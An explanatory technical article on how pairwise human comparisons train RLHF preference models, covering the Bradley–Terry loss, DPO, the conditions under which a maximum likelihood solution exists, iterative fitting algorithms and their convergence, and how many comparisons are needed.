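# Pairwise Comparison for Training Preference Models: How It Works and When It Converges

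## How are pairwise judgements collected and used to train a preference model?

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it so that, of two responses to the same prompt, the one people prefer tends to get the higher score. They train it this way because nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a good poem, but most people can say which of two attempts they like better. The preference model, often called a reward model, then scores responses in place of human judges while a developer trains a language model on far more responses than people could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on comparisons, each of which is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

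### One comparison from start to end

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, which serves as the prompt, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, at the beach. One model's summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another model's summary mentions a first date, a bicycle ride to the beach and some nerves. Suppose an evaluator reads the post and both summaries and picks the second. Her choice is the label, and it is stored as a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. All pairwise datasets of human preferences contain at least these three items, according to Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. The triple alone doesn't record why she chose that summary or how close the decision was.

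The responses usually come from the policy, the language model that the developer wants to improve. Stiennon's team also included summaries written by earlier models and by the posts' human authors.

To build the scoring model, the team took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer, with random starting weights, that outputs one number. In training, the model scores the post once with the chosen summary and once with the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the chosen summary is the logistic function of its score minus the rejected summary's score. If the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, that probability is 69%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. In this example the loss is 0.37, but it would have been 1.17 if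 the evaluator had picked the other summary. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons, and a comparison has the largest effect on the weights when the model ranks its two summaries in the wrong order.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions, so the team shifted the final scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero.

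The network is trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists as one of the method's presumptions that the model's only preferences come from the collected data. This is far from obvious, because the network may already have picked up preferences from the earlier text.

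### Who judges, and what they record

Paid contractors supplied most of the early data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 of them for the InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) checked how well crowdworkers wrote, but not whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. At one stage, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, so the preferences of a very small group can strongly affect the scores.

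Users can also supply judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, shows an example in which a ChatGPT user sees two answers side by side and is asked to choose the better one. Some companies train on such choices, while others use them only to evaluate models. Another AI model can also act as the judge, usually by applying written criteria. In some domains, a program can label the pair, for example by preferring a correct solution to a mathematics problem over an incorrect one.

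The instructions given to labellers define what "better" means. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) needed only one or two sentences of instructions per task, because their contractors compared video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each lasting a second or two. Text is harder to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) supplied written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but their summarisers still mostly copied whole sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon's team responded by training its labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback.

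Even careful instructions put some goals ahead of others. Ouyang's team asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Bai's team told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

Evaluators sometimes have no preference between two options, and projects have handled this differently. Christiano's contractors could call two clips equally good, in which case the label counted half for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was left out of the database. The public dataset from *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, records the strength of each preference from −1 to 1. The project treated a zero as a half-and-half label and otherwise kept only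 the sign. Bai's interface also recorded strength, but the team threw out every comparison at the weakest level and gave all the others equal weight. Lambert describes 5-point scales with a tie in the middle and 8-point scales that don't allow ties. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, he reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

A developer must also decide whether to collect another judgement on the same pair or label a new pair. Evaluators disagree often enough for this choice to matter. Ziegler's team sent 5% of its queries to five labellers each to measure agreement, and collected one answer for each of the rest. Shen and colleagues note a more recent move towards smaller datasets with several annotators.

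Some teams get more comparisons from each reading of a prompt by having labellers rank several responses. Ouyang's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because the same responses recur in them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training labels at the expense of new ones. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step prevented the overfitting.

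| Work | Judges | What they recorded | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors | Better clip, tie or incomparable | 700 comparisons per simulated robotics task |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI labellers | Best of four texts | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors | Better of two summaries | About 64,000 comparisons |
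| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 33,000 prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Better of two chat responses, with strength | About 162,000 comparisons |

These amounts are in different units. Ouyang's 33,000 prompts would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each labeller ranked per prompt. Shen and colleagues say public datasets usually have 10,000 to 300,000 examples, though they also cite Meta's work on Llama 2, which used 2.9 million.

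### From scores to a better policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The penalty keeps the responses varied and close to the kind of text the preference model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

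Many teams then repeat the process. Bai's team retrained its preference models and policies about once a week for five weeks and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. Ziegler's team compared continuing collection with collecting all the judgements in advance. Labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing collection 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but it made no clear difference for simple stylistic tasks.

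Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate scoring model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting policy and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For any scores $r(x,y)$, the policy with the best balance of score and penalty is known exactly:

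$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only that difference. A developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the scores used to be and minimise, over the same triples of prompt $x$, chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$,

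$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Without that weighting, the authors found, the language model can degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as PPO.

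It needs no sampling from the policy during training. But it makes the same assumption about how people choose and uses the same labels, so gaps in the comparisons affect it too.

### How the method developed

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed using pairwise comparisons to measure qualities that no instrument can measure directly. He reasoned that a person's impression of an object varies from one occasion to the next, so how often people judge one object heavier than another indicates how far apart the two are on a scale of perceived weight. He soon applied the method to attitudes, asking people which of two statements about capital punishment was more favourable.

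In a 1929 paper on tournaments, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave each competitor a "playing strength", made the chance of winning proportional to it, and set out an iterative procedure for calculating the strengths from the results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the same model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Elo chess ratings use the same idea.

Christiano's team applied the model to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from human comparisons covering less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Teaching a backflip took about an hour of a person's time. Two years later, Ziegler's team used the approach to fine-tune a language model, GPT-2. After training on only 5,000 human choices, the fine-tuned model produced stylistic continuations that people preferred to the original model's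 86% of the time.

Stiennon's team then found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. This result helps explain why the method spread. By 2022, Ouyang's team had extended the method from summaries to instructions in general, and Bai's team had extended it to open-ended conversation.

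### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use comparisons mainly where no program can check the answer, such as for judging tone or clarity. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, often through specialist vendors. A small contract costs around $500,000 and provides weekly batches of data over about six weeks, though buyers tend to discard much of the early data. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many newcomers rely on AI judges instead of people. It is unknown what mix of human and AI labels the leading laboratories use.

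Comparisons have also become a standard way to rank finished models. On the public site Arena, visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula is used both to rank models and to train preference models, but the items being scored are models in the first case and individual responses in the second. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 136,000 comparisons among 53 models in an Arena dataset, and 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses in Anthropic's. The second dataset has too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately, so the scores have to come from a function shared by all prompts and responses.

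### Three meanings of "converge"

Authors who write that preference learning converges may mean any of three things, and one can hold while the others fail.

Convergence may mean that the fitting procedure reaches its optimum on a fixed set of comparisons. When each item has its own free score, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores under which the observed labels are most probable, whenever that estimate exists. Fang and colleagues describe a faster procedure that can diverge on certain patterns of comparisons if it updates all scores at once. Neural networks have no comparable general guarantee, and developers often do not want the optimum. Ziegler's team, for example, stopped after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

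Statisticians usually use "convergence" to mean that the fitted scores approach a target as comparisons accumulate, a property they call consistency. If evaluators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the target is the set of true scores, up to a constant. If they don't, the scores may still converge, but to different values. In either case, the scores that exactly optimize the fit to a hundred comparisons can still be far from the target.

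Developers care most about whether a policy trained on the scores comes close to the best one available. Christiano's team tested this on tasks with a known true reward by checking whether their agent earned nearly as much of it as an agent trained on it directly. Lambert points out in a lecture that the convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward in closed form, whereas a learned preference model is noisy and changes whenever developers retrain it. Training also moves the policy towards responses that no evaluator has compared, so a preference model that is accurate on the collected pairs can still reward bad responses.

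## How are comparisons turned into scores, and when does a solution exist?

The mathematics is simplest when the set of items is fixed and each item has its own score, with no neural network involved. The items might be chess players, language models on a leaderboard or a few responses to one prompt. Statisticians know exactly when a best set of scores exists in this case, and several procedures are guaranteed to find it. Preference models are trained with the same loss, but most of these guarantees no longer hold.

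### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Give item $i$ the score $s_i$, and say that $i$ beats $j$ when an evaluator prefers $i$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $s_i - s_j$, so each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Zermelo called $\gamma_i = e^{s_i}$ the playing strength of item $i$, and an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

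Other curves could turn a score difference into a probability. Fang and colleagues cite an argument for the Bradley–Terry curve that starts from each item's expected total number of wins. Of all the win probabilities that match those totals, the Bradley–Terry ones have the most entropy, which means roughly that they require the fewest assumptions beyond the totals.

The loss follows from the model in two steps. If the labels are independent of each other, the probability of the whole dataset is the product, over all comparisons, of $\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

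$$L(s) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) = -\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores with the lowest loss.

Pairs taken from one labeller's ranking break the independence assumption, but many teams use the same loss. The derivation also assumes that whoever picked the pairs ignored how good the items are.

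Fitting the scores is ordinary logistic regression, in which the predicted log-odds are a weighted sum of input features. Each comparison of $i$ with $j$ is a row of features with $+1$ for $i$, $-1$ for $j$ and zeros for all other items. The weighted sum is then $s_i - s_j$, and the fitted weights are the scores. The regression has no intercept, so swapping the two items turns a prediction of 70% into one of 30%. Sports statisticians sometimes add a term for home advantage, and a similar term could capture a tendency among evaluators to favour whichever response they see first.

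### The additive constant

Adding the same constant to every score leaves each difference $s_i - s_j$ unchanged, so the labels cannot determine that constant. Analysts fix it by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one reference item's score to zero. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation for the sum-to-zero convention, on the grounds that it gives the estimates the smallest variance.

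The comparisons determine the scores up to a single additive constant only if the comparison graph is connected, so that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own arbitrary constant, and the labels don't determine how items in different pieces compare. The graph for preference data is always in pieces, because evaluators compare responses to the same prompt. A developer could therefore add any function of the prompt to a preference model's scores without changing any predicted label. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, the comparisons provide no evidence that the first response is better.

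### Thurstone's version

In Thurstone's model, an evaluator's impression of item $i$ equals its score $s_i$ plus a random error from a normal distribution, and she prefers the item that made the stronger impression. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $\Phi((s_i - s_j)/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. The two models nearly agree on close contests but differ on lopsided ones. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C's chance of beating A is about one in 360 under the Bradley–Terry model and about one in 2,000 under Thurstone's.

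### An example with three responses

Suppose evaluators compare response A with response B ten times and prefer A seven times. They also compare B with response C ten times and prefer B seven times. Nobody compares A with C.

The loss is lowest when the model predicts 70% for each of the two pairs. That requires a score difference of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, between A and B and between B and C. With scores that sum to zero, A gets about 0.85, B gets 0 and C gets about −0.85. The difference between A and C is $2\ln(7/3)$, about 1.69, so the predicted chance that A beats C is about 0.84. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since $7/3 \times 7/3 = 49/9$, which is a probability of 49/58.

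This prediction about an unobserved pair depends on the assumption that score differences add up. Evaluators could prefer C to A, in which case no set of scores would fit all three pairs. Ten labels per pair also leave considerable sampling error.

At the maximum likelihood estimate, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Here A has 7 wins, B has 10 (3 against A and 7 against C) and C has 3. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero gives this condition:

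$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, \sigma(s_i - s_j),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Once it is settled who met whom and how often, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins.

### When no finite solution exists

Now suppose A wins all ten comparisons with B. If the difference between their scores is 3, the model gives this run of wins a probability of 62%. A difference of 5 gives 94%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.95%. Raising A's score always improves the fit, so A has no best finite score. The difference between B and C is still 0.85.

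An unbeaten item is the most obvious case with no solution, but a solution can also fail to exist when every item has both wins and losses. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won every comparison with C and D. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount then always improves the fit.

The Zermelo–Ford condition covers all such cases. It requires that, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. Fang and colleagues credit L. R. Ford with the proof, published in 1957, that a finite and unique maximum likelihood estimate exists if and only if this condition holds (unique once a convention has fixed the constant). Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the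 arrows. This property, called strong connectivity, is stricter than having a connected comparison graph. If the graph is connected but not strongly connected, some score differences grow without limit, and if it is disconnected, some have no determined value. A tie counted as half a win for each side adds an arrow in both directions.

Repeating the comparisons usually solves the problem for a small set of items. Suppose that in the three-response example, one response in each pair has a 70% chance of winning. With ten comparisons per pair, there is about a 5.6% chance that one side wins all ten in at least one pair, which leaves no finite solution. With twenty per pair, the chance falls to about 0.16%. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove that for any fixed set of items with a connected comparison graph,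 the probability that the estimate exists approaches one as the number of comparisons on every link grows.

Large, sparse datasets often do not meet the condition. In *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019) examined 65,030 matches among 8,631 chess players and 161,584 judgements about which of two images, from a set of 6,123, better expressed amusement. Both comparison graphs were disconnected, so neither dataset had a maximum likelihood estimate. To get one, they had to cut each dataset down to a connected sample, which left 985 players and 252 images.

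Anthropic's preference dataset has twice as many responses as comparisons, so a typical response appears once and either wins or loses. If every response had its own free score, half the scores would go to plus infinity and half to minus infinity.

### How regularisation restores a solution

The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large scores, such as the ridge penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$. The original loss is never negative, and the penalty grows without limit as the scores grow, so the total has a minimum at finite scores. This minimum is unique, whatever the outcomes. The penalty also fixes the additive constant, because the total is lowest when the scores sum to zero.

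The size of the scores then depends partly on the penalty. Suppose A and B are the only items, and A wins all ten comparisons. With $c = 1$, the best score difference is 2.13, which gives A an 89% chance of winning the next comparison. With $c = 0.1$, the difference is 3.91 and the chance is 98%. The ten labels show that A is probably much better than B, but they set no upper limit on how much better.

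In Bayesian terms, a ridge penalty is a normal prior on the scores, centered at zero. Another option is to add imaginary comparisons. Giving A and B one imaginary win each changes A's record to 11 wins out of 12, which makes the score difference $\ln 11$, or about 2.40. Fang and colleagues describe a 2017 study by J. T. Whelan that judged several priors against four requirements. The normal prior and one equivalent to adding imaginary comparisons met all four. Other common choices, including the Dirichlet prior, failed at least one.

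### Why the log-likelihood is concave

When a solution exists, it is easy to find because the log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so any local maximum is a global maximum. If $d$ is the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's, one comparison contributes $\log \sigma(d)$ to the log-likelihood. The first derivative of this term, $1 - \sigma(d)$, is always positive, and its second derivative, $-\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, is always negative, so the term is concave in $d$. Since $d$ is a linear function of the scores, the term is also concave in the scores, and so is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of these terms.

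Suppose all the scores move at once, with item $i$ moving at rate $v_i$. The second derivative of the log-likelihood along that direction is

$$-\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(v_i - v_j)^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$. This is zero only if $v_i = v_j$ for every pair that evaluators compared. On a connected graph, that means moving every score by the same amount, which is the additive constant again. In every other direction the function bends strictly downwards, so there cannot be two different best sets of scores.

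The formula also explains why some datasets are slow to fit. If only a few comparisons join two large groups of items, shifting all the scores in one group relative to the other hardly changes the log-likelihood, so a procedure that follows the slope adjusts the gap between the groups slowly.

### Zermelo's iteration

No general formula gives the scores directly, but Zermelo's procedure finds them by repetition. In terms of strengths, the condition that expected wins equal actual wins is $W_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$, where $W_i$ is item $i$'s total wins. Solving for the $\gamma_i$ in the numerator gives the update

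$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

Start the three-response example with every strength equal to 1. A has 7 wins, and its denominator is $10/(1+1) = 5$, so its new strength is 1.4. B has 10 wins and a denominator of $5 + 5$, so it stays at 1. C has 3 wins and a denominator of 5, which gives 0.6. The predicted chance that A beats B is now $1.4/2.4$, or 58%. A second round starts from these values:

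- A becomes $7 \div (10/2.4) = 1.68$.
- B becomes $10 \div (10/2.4 + 10/1.6) = 0.96$.
- C becomes $3 \div (10/1.6) = 0.48$.

The chance that A beats B is now 64%, and further rounds bring it to 70%. Programs usually rescale the strengths after each round so that their product is one, which leaves every ratio the same.

Each round improves the fit because the procedure is a minorisation–maximisation (MM) algorithm. The log-likelihood is hard to maximise directly because its terms of the form $-\log(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$ tie the items together. The procedure works around these terms as follows.

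1. For any positive $x$, $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x$ to the new value of $\gamma_i + \gamma_j$ divided by its current value gives a lower bound on each awkward term. The bound is exact at the current strengths.
2. Replacing the awkward terms with their bounds gives a simpler function that is never above the log-likelihood and touches it at the current strengths. This is the minorisation. In the simpler function each item has its own separate part, $W_i \log \gamma_i - \gamma_i \sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i^{\text{old}} + \gamma_j^{\text{old}})$, plus a constant.
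3. Maximising each part separately gives Zermelo's update.

The simpler function has a higher value at the new strengths than at the old ones, where it equaled the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is never lower than the simpler function, so it rises too. When the Zermelo–Ford condition holds, the procedure converges to the maximum likelihood estimate from any positive starting strengths.

Gradient descent uses the same information to change each score by the item's actual wins minus its expected wins, multiplied by a step size. If all scores start equal and the step size is 0.1, A moves up by 0.2 because it has two more wins than expected, C moves down by 0.2, and B stays where it is. The Elo system applies this rule after every game.

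### How fast the procedures converge

Both procedures converge linearly, which means that after some point each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall in the log-likelihood. Vojnovic and colleagues worked out what determines that fraction. The number of rounds needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the maximum is at most proportional to

$$\frac{D}{\lambda_2}\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

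where $D$ is the largest number of comparisons that any one item takes part in. The other quantity, $\lambda_2$, is the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number for each pair elsewhere. It is zero for a disconnected graph and small for a graph with a weak link.

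The bound depends heavily on which pairs evaluators compare. With 100 items and ten comparisons for each pair compared, $D/\lambda_2$ is about 1 if they compare every pair, but about 2,000 if they compare each item only with its neighbours in a line. The bound also gets worse as the scores spread out, more quickly for Zermelo's procedure than for gradient descent.

In practice, Zermelo's procedure often does better than the bounds suggest. Fang and colleagues ran it and gradient descent on tennis results, contests among vervet monkeys and pupils' answers to algebra problems. Zermelo's procedure needed far fewer passes through the data on all three, including the tennis graph, which had especially weak links between some of its parts. Gradient descent was competitive only on simulated data with randomly placed links.

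#### A slowdown caused by weak priors

Vojnovic's team found that adding a prior can make the procedure much slower. They studied a common choice, a Gamma distribution for each strength, with shape $k$ and rate $b$. This prior adds $k - 1$ to the wins and $b$ to the denominator in Zermelo's update. The bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to $D/b$, so it becomes arbitrarily large as $b$ approaches zero, even though a smaller $b$ means a weaker prior. When $b$ is exactly zero and $k = 1$, there is no prior and the procedure runs at its original speed.

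The additive constant explains this. Without a prior, all values of the constant are equally good, so the procedure does not have to find a particular one. A weak prior makes one value only slightly better than the others, so the procedure takes many small steps towards it while the predictions barely change.

The remedy is to rescale all the strengths after every round so that they add up to $n(k-1)/b$, where $n$ is the number of items. This multiplies the strengths by the best constant in one step and leaves the predictions unchanged. On results for 83 racing drivers, the procedure took 11 rounds with no prior, 695 with $b = 0.01$, and 11 with $b = 0.01$ and rescaling. With a much stricter stopping rule, it took 22, 4,029 and 22 rounds, respectively.

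The target sum matters because rescaling the strengths to add up to one instead sometimes made the fit worse from one round to the next, and with a strong prior the procedure did not converge. Rescaling also doesn't help much when the comparison graph is disconnected, since only the prior then connects the separate parts. On the full chess data with $b = 0.01$, the procedure took 2,217 rounds without rescaling and 2,291 with it.

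#### The 2026 analysis of Zermelo-type iterations

In 2023 M. E. J. Newman rearranged Zermelo's equation into a different update:

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_j/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}.$$

It has the same solution and usually converges much faster. In the three-response example, it starts from equal strengths, updates A, then B, then C, and reaches the exact answer on the second pass.

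Han and colleagues found that the speed depends on updating the items one at a time, so that each update uses the latest values of the others. Updating all the items at once can prevent convergence, even in the three-response example. If A, B and C start at strengths of 7/3, 2 and 3/7 and are updated together, the predicted chance that A beats B alternates forever between 54% and 82% instead of settling at 70%. This happens when the items fall into two groups and every comparison is between the groups, as they do here, with B in one group and A and C in the other. Data from school tests have this form, because each "comparison" is between a pupil and a question.

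The team also measured the factor by which each pass multiplies the remaining error once the strengths are close to the solution. A smaller factor means faster convergence. The values below are for 500 simulated items with widely spread strengths and 100 comparisons on each link.

| Links in the comparison graph | Zermelo, all at once | Zermelo, one at a time | Newman, all at once | Newman, one at a time |
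|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Mostly within two clusters | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Mostly between two groups | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

When links are evenly spread, Zermelo's update takes about 42 passes to cut the error by a factor of 1,000 and Newman's takes about 4, with both applied one item at a time. When links are clustered, Zermelo's takes about 73 passes and Newman's about 20, so a weak link between clusters slows both methods.

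Newman proved that one-at-a-time updating converges from any starting point, and Han's team later proved that it converges from any point close enough to the solution. Newman's version has been proved to be the fastest of its family only for graphs in which every comparison pairs an item from one group with an item from another, with a particular order of updating and outcomes that match their expected values exactly. For other graphs, the evidence comes from experiments.

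### What is lost when a neural network supplies the scores

A preference model minimises the same loss but computes every score with one shared set of weights, so it can score responses that appear in only one comparison or in none. Fang and colleagues describe this as a change from estimating parameters on a connected graph to learning a function from disconnected local comparisons.

The loss is still convex in the scores, but the scores are no longer linear in the weights that training adjusts. For example, a network might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, with the difference between the chosen and rejected scores equal to their product, $ab$. The loss is 0.31 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but 0.69 at the midpoint, where both are zero. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than the average of its two ends, so this loss is not convex in the weights. The slope at zero is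 also zero in every direction, so gradient descent that started there would stay there, even though weights on either side give a lower loss.

The proofs above therefore do not apply. Gradient descent may settle on weights that are not the best, different starting weights can lead to different models, and the bounds based on $D/\lambda_2$ cannot be used to estimate training time. Zermelo's and Newman's updates cannot be used either, because they set each item's strength separately. The guarantees hold again if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only those weights, since that is logistic regression. Even then, developers usually train on small random batches of comparisons, and Vojnovic and colleagues note that standard stochastic gradient descent converges more slowly than the linear rate.

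Scores can also grow without limit when a network is flexible enough to give the chosen response the higher score in every training pair. Doubling all the scores, which only requires doubling the weights of a linear final layer, then lowers the loss on every pair. For example, doubling a difference of 0.8 halves the loss to 0.18. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite weights are best. Conflicting labels on the same pair prevent this, because no scores can then order every comparison correctly, but most projects collect only one label for most pairs. The scores of such a model stay finite because of a penalty on the weights or because the developer stops training, and its predicted probabilities depend partly on the size of the penalty or when training stops.

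## How many comparisons are needed to score a fixed set of items?

To rank a fixed set of items, such as ten chatbots or five answers to one prompt, evaluators can compare the same items repeatedly. If their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, at a rate that can be calculated. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how close the items are in quality and which pairs the evaluators compare.

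An estimate is consistent if the chance of an error larger than any given tolerance shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. Dykstra proved in 1960 that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent when evaluators compare every pair of items more and more often, according to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). Evaluators can also leave some pairs out. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) point out in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a fixed list, it is enough for the comparison graph to be connected and for the number of comparisons on every link to keep growing. But consistency alone doesn't establish how many comparisons are enough.

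### What one label is worth

Let $p$ be the true probability that item $i$ beats item $j$. The Fisher information in a label is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, and it measures how much the label narrows down the score difference. For the Bradley–Terry model the curvature is $p(1-p)$ whichever item wins, so the information is also $p(1-p)$. Information from independent labels adds up. After $m$ comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated score difference is therefore about

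$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

A label carries the most information, 0.25, when the two items are equally good. It carries 0.09 when one item wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time.

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, and a developer wants to be about 95% confident that the two are not tied. If they were tied, A's observed share of wins over $m$ comparisons would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/m}$. The observed share has to differ from 50% by at least 1.96 standard errors. Setting $1.96\sqrt{0.25/m}$ equal to the gap of 0.10 gives $m = 96.04$, so the developer needs 97 comparisons. For a true preference of 55%, the gap is 0.05 and the developer needs 385. Halving the gap quadruples $m$.

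These numbers are too low to detect the preference reliably. With 97 comparisons, an observed share of 60% only just passes the test. If the true share is also 60%, the observed share will fall below it about half the time, and the test will miss the preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the developer needs about 194 comparisons if the true share is 60% and 783 if it is 55%.

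### How comparisons combine across a list

With more than two items, a comparison of A with B also helps to place A relative to C, provided that something links B to C. The graph's Laplacian matrix records these links. For the earlier three-response example, with ten comparisons of A with B and ten of B with C, it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 & 0 \\ -10 & 20 & -10 \\ 0 & -10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

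If the scores change by amounts $v_1, v_2, \dots$, then $v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. A small value means the change hardly alters the score differences between compared items, so it is hard to detect from the labels. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the smallest value this expression can take when the changes sum to zero and their squares sum to one. In this example it is 10, and the change that produces it raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged.

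This eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity, which limits the accuracy of the scores as well as the speed of the fitting procedures. It is also commonly called the Fiedler value, and Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023) call it the Fiedler eigenvalue in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*.

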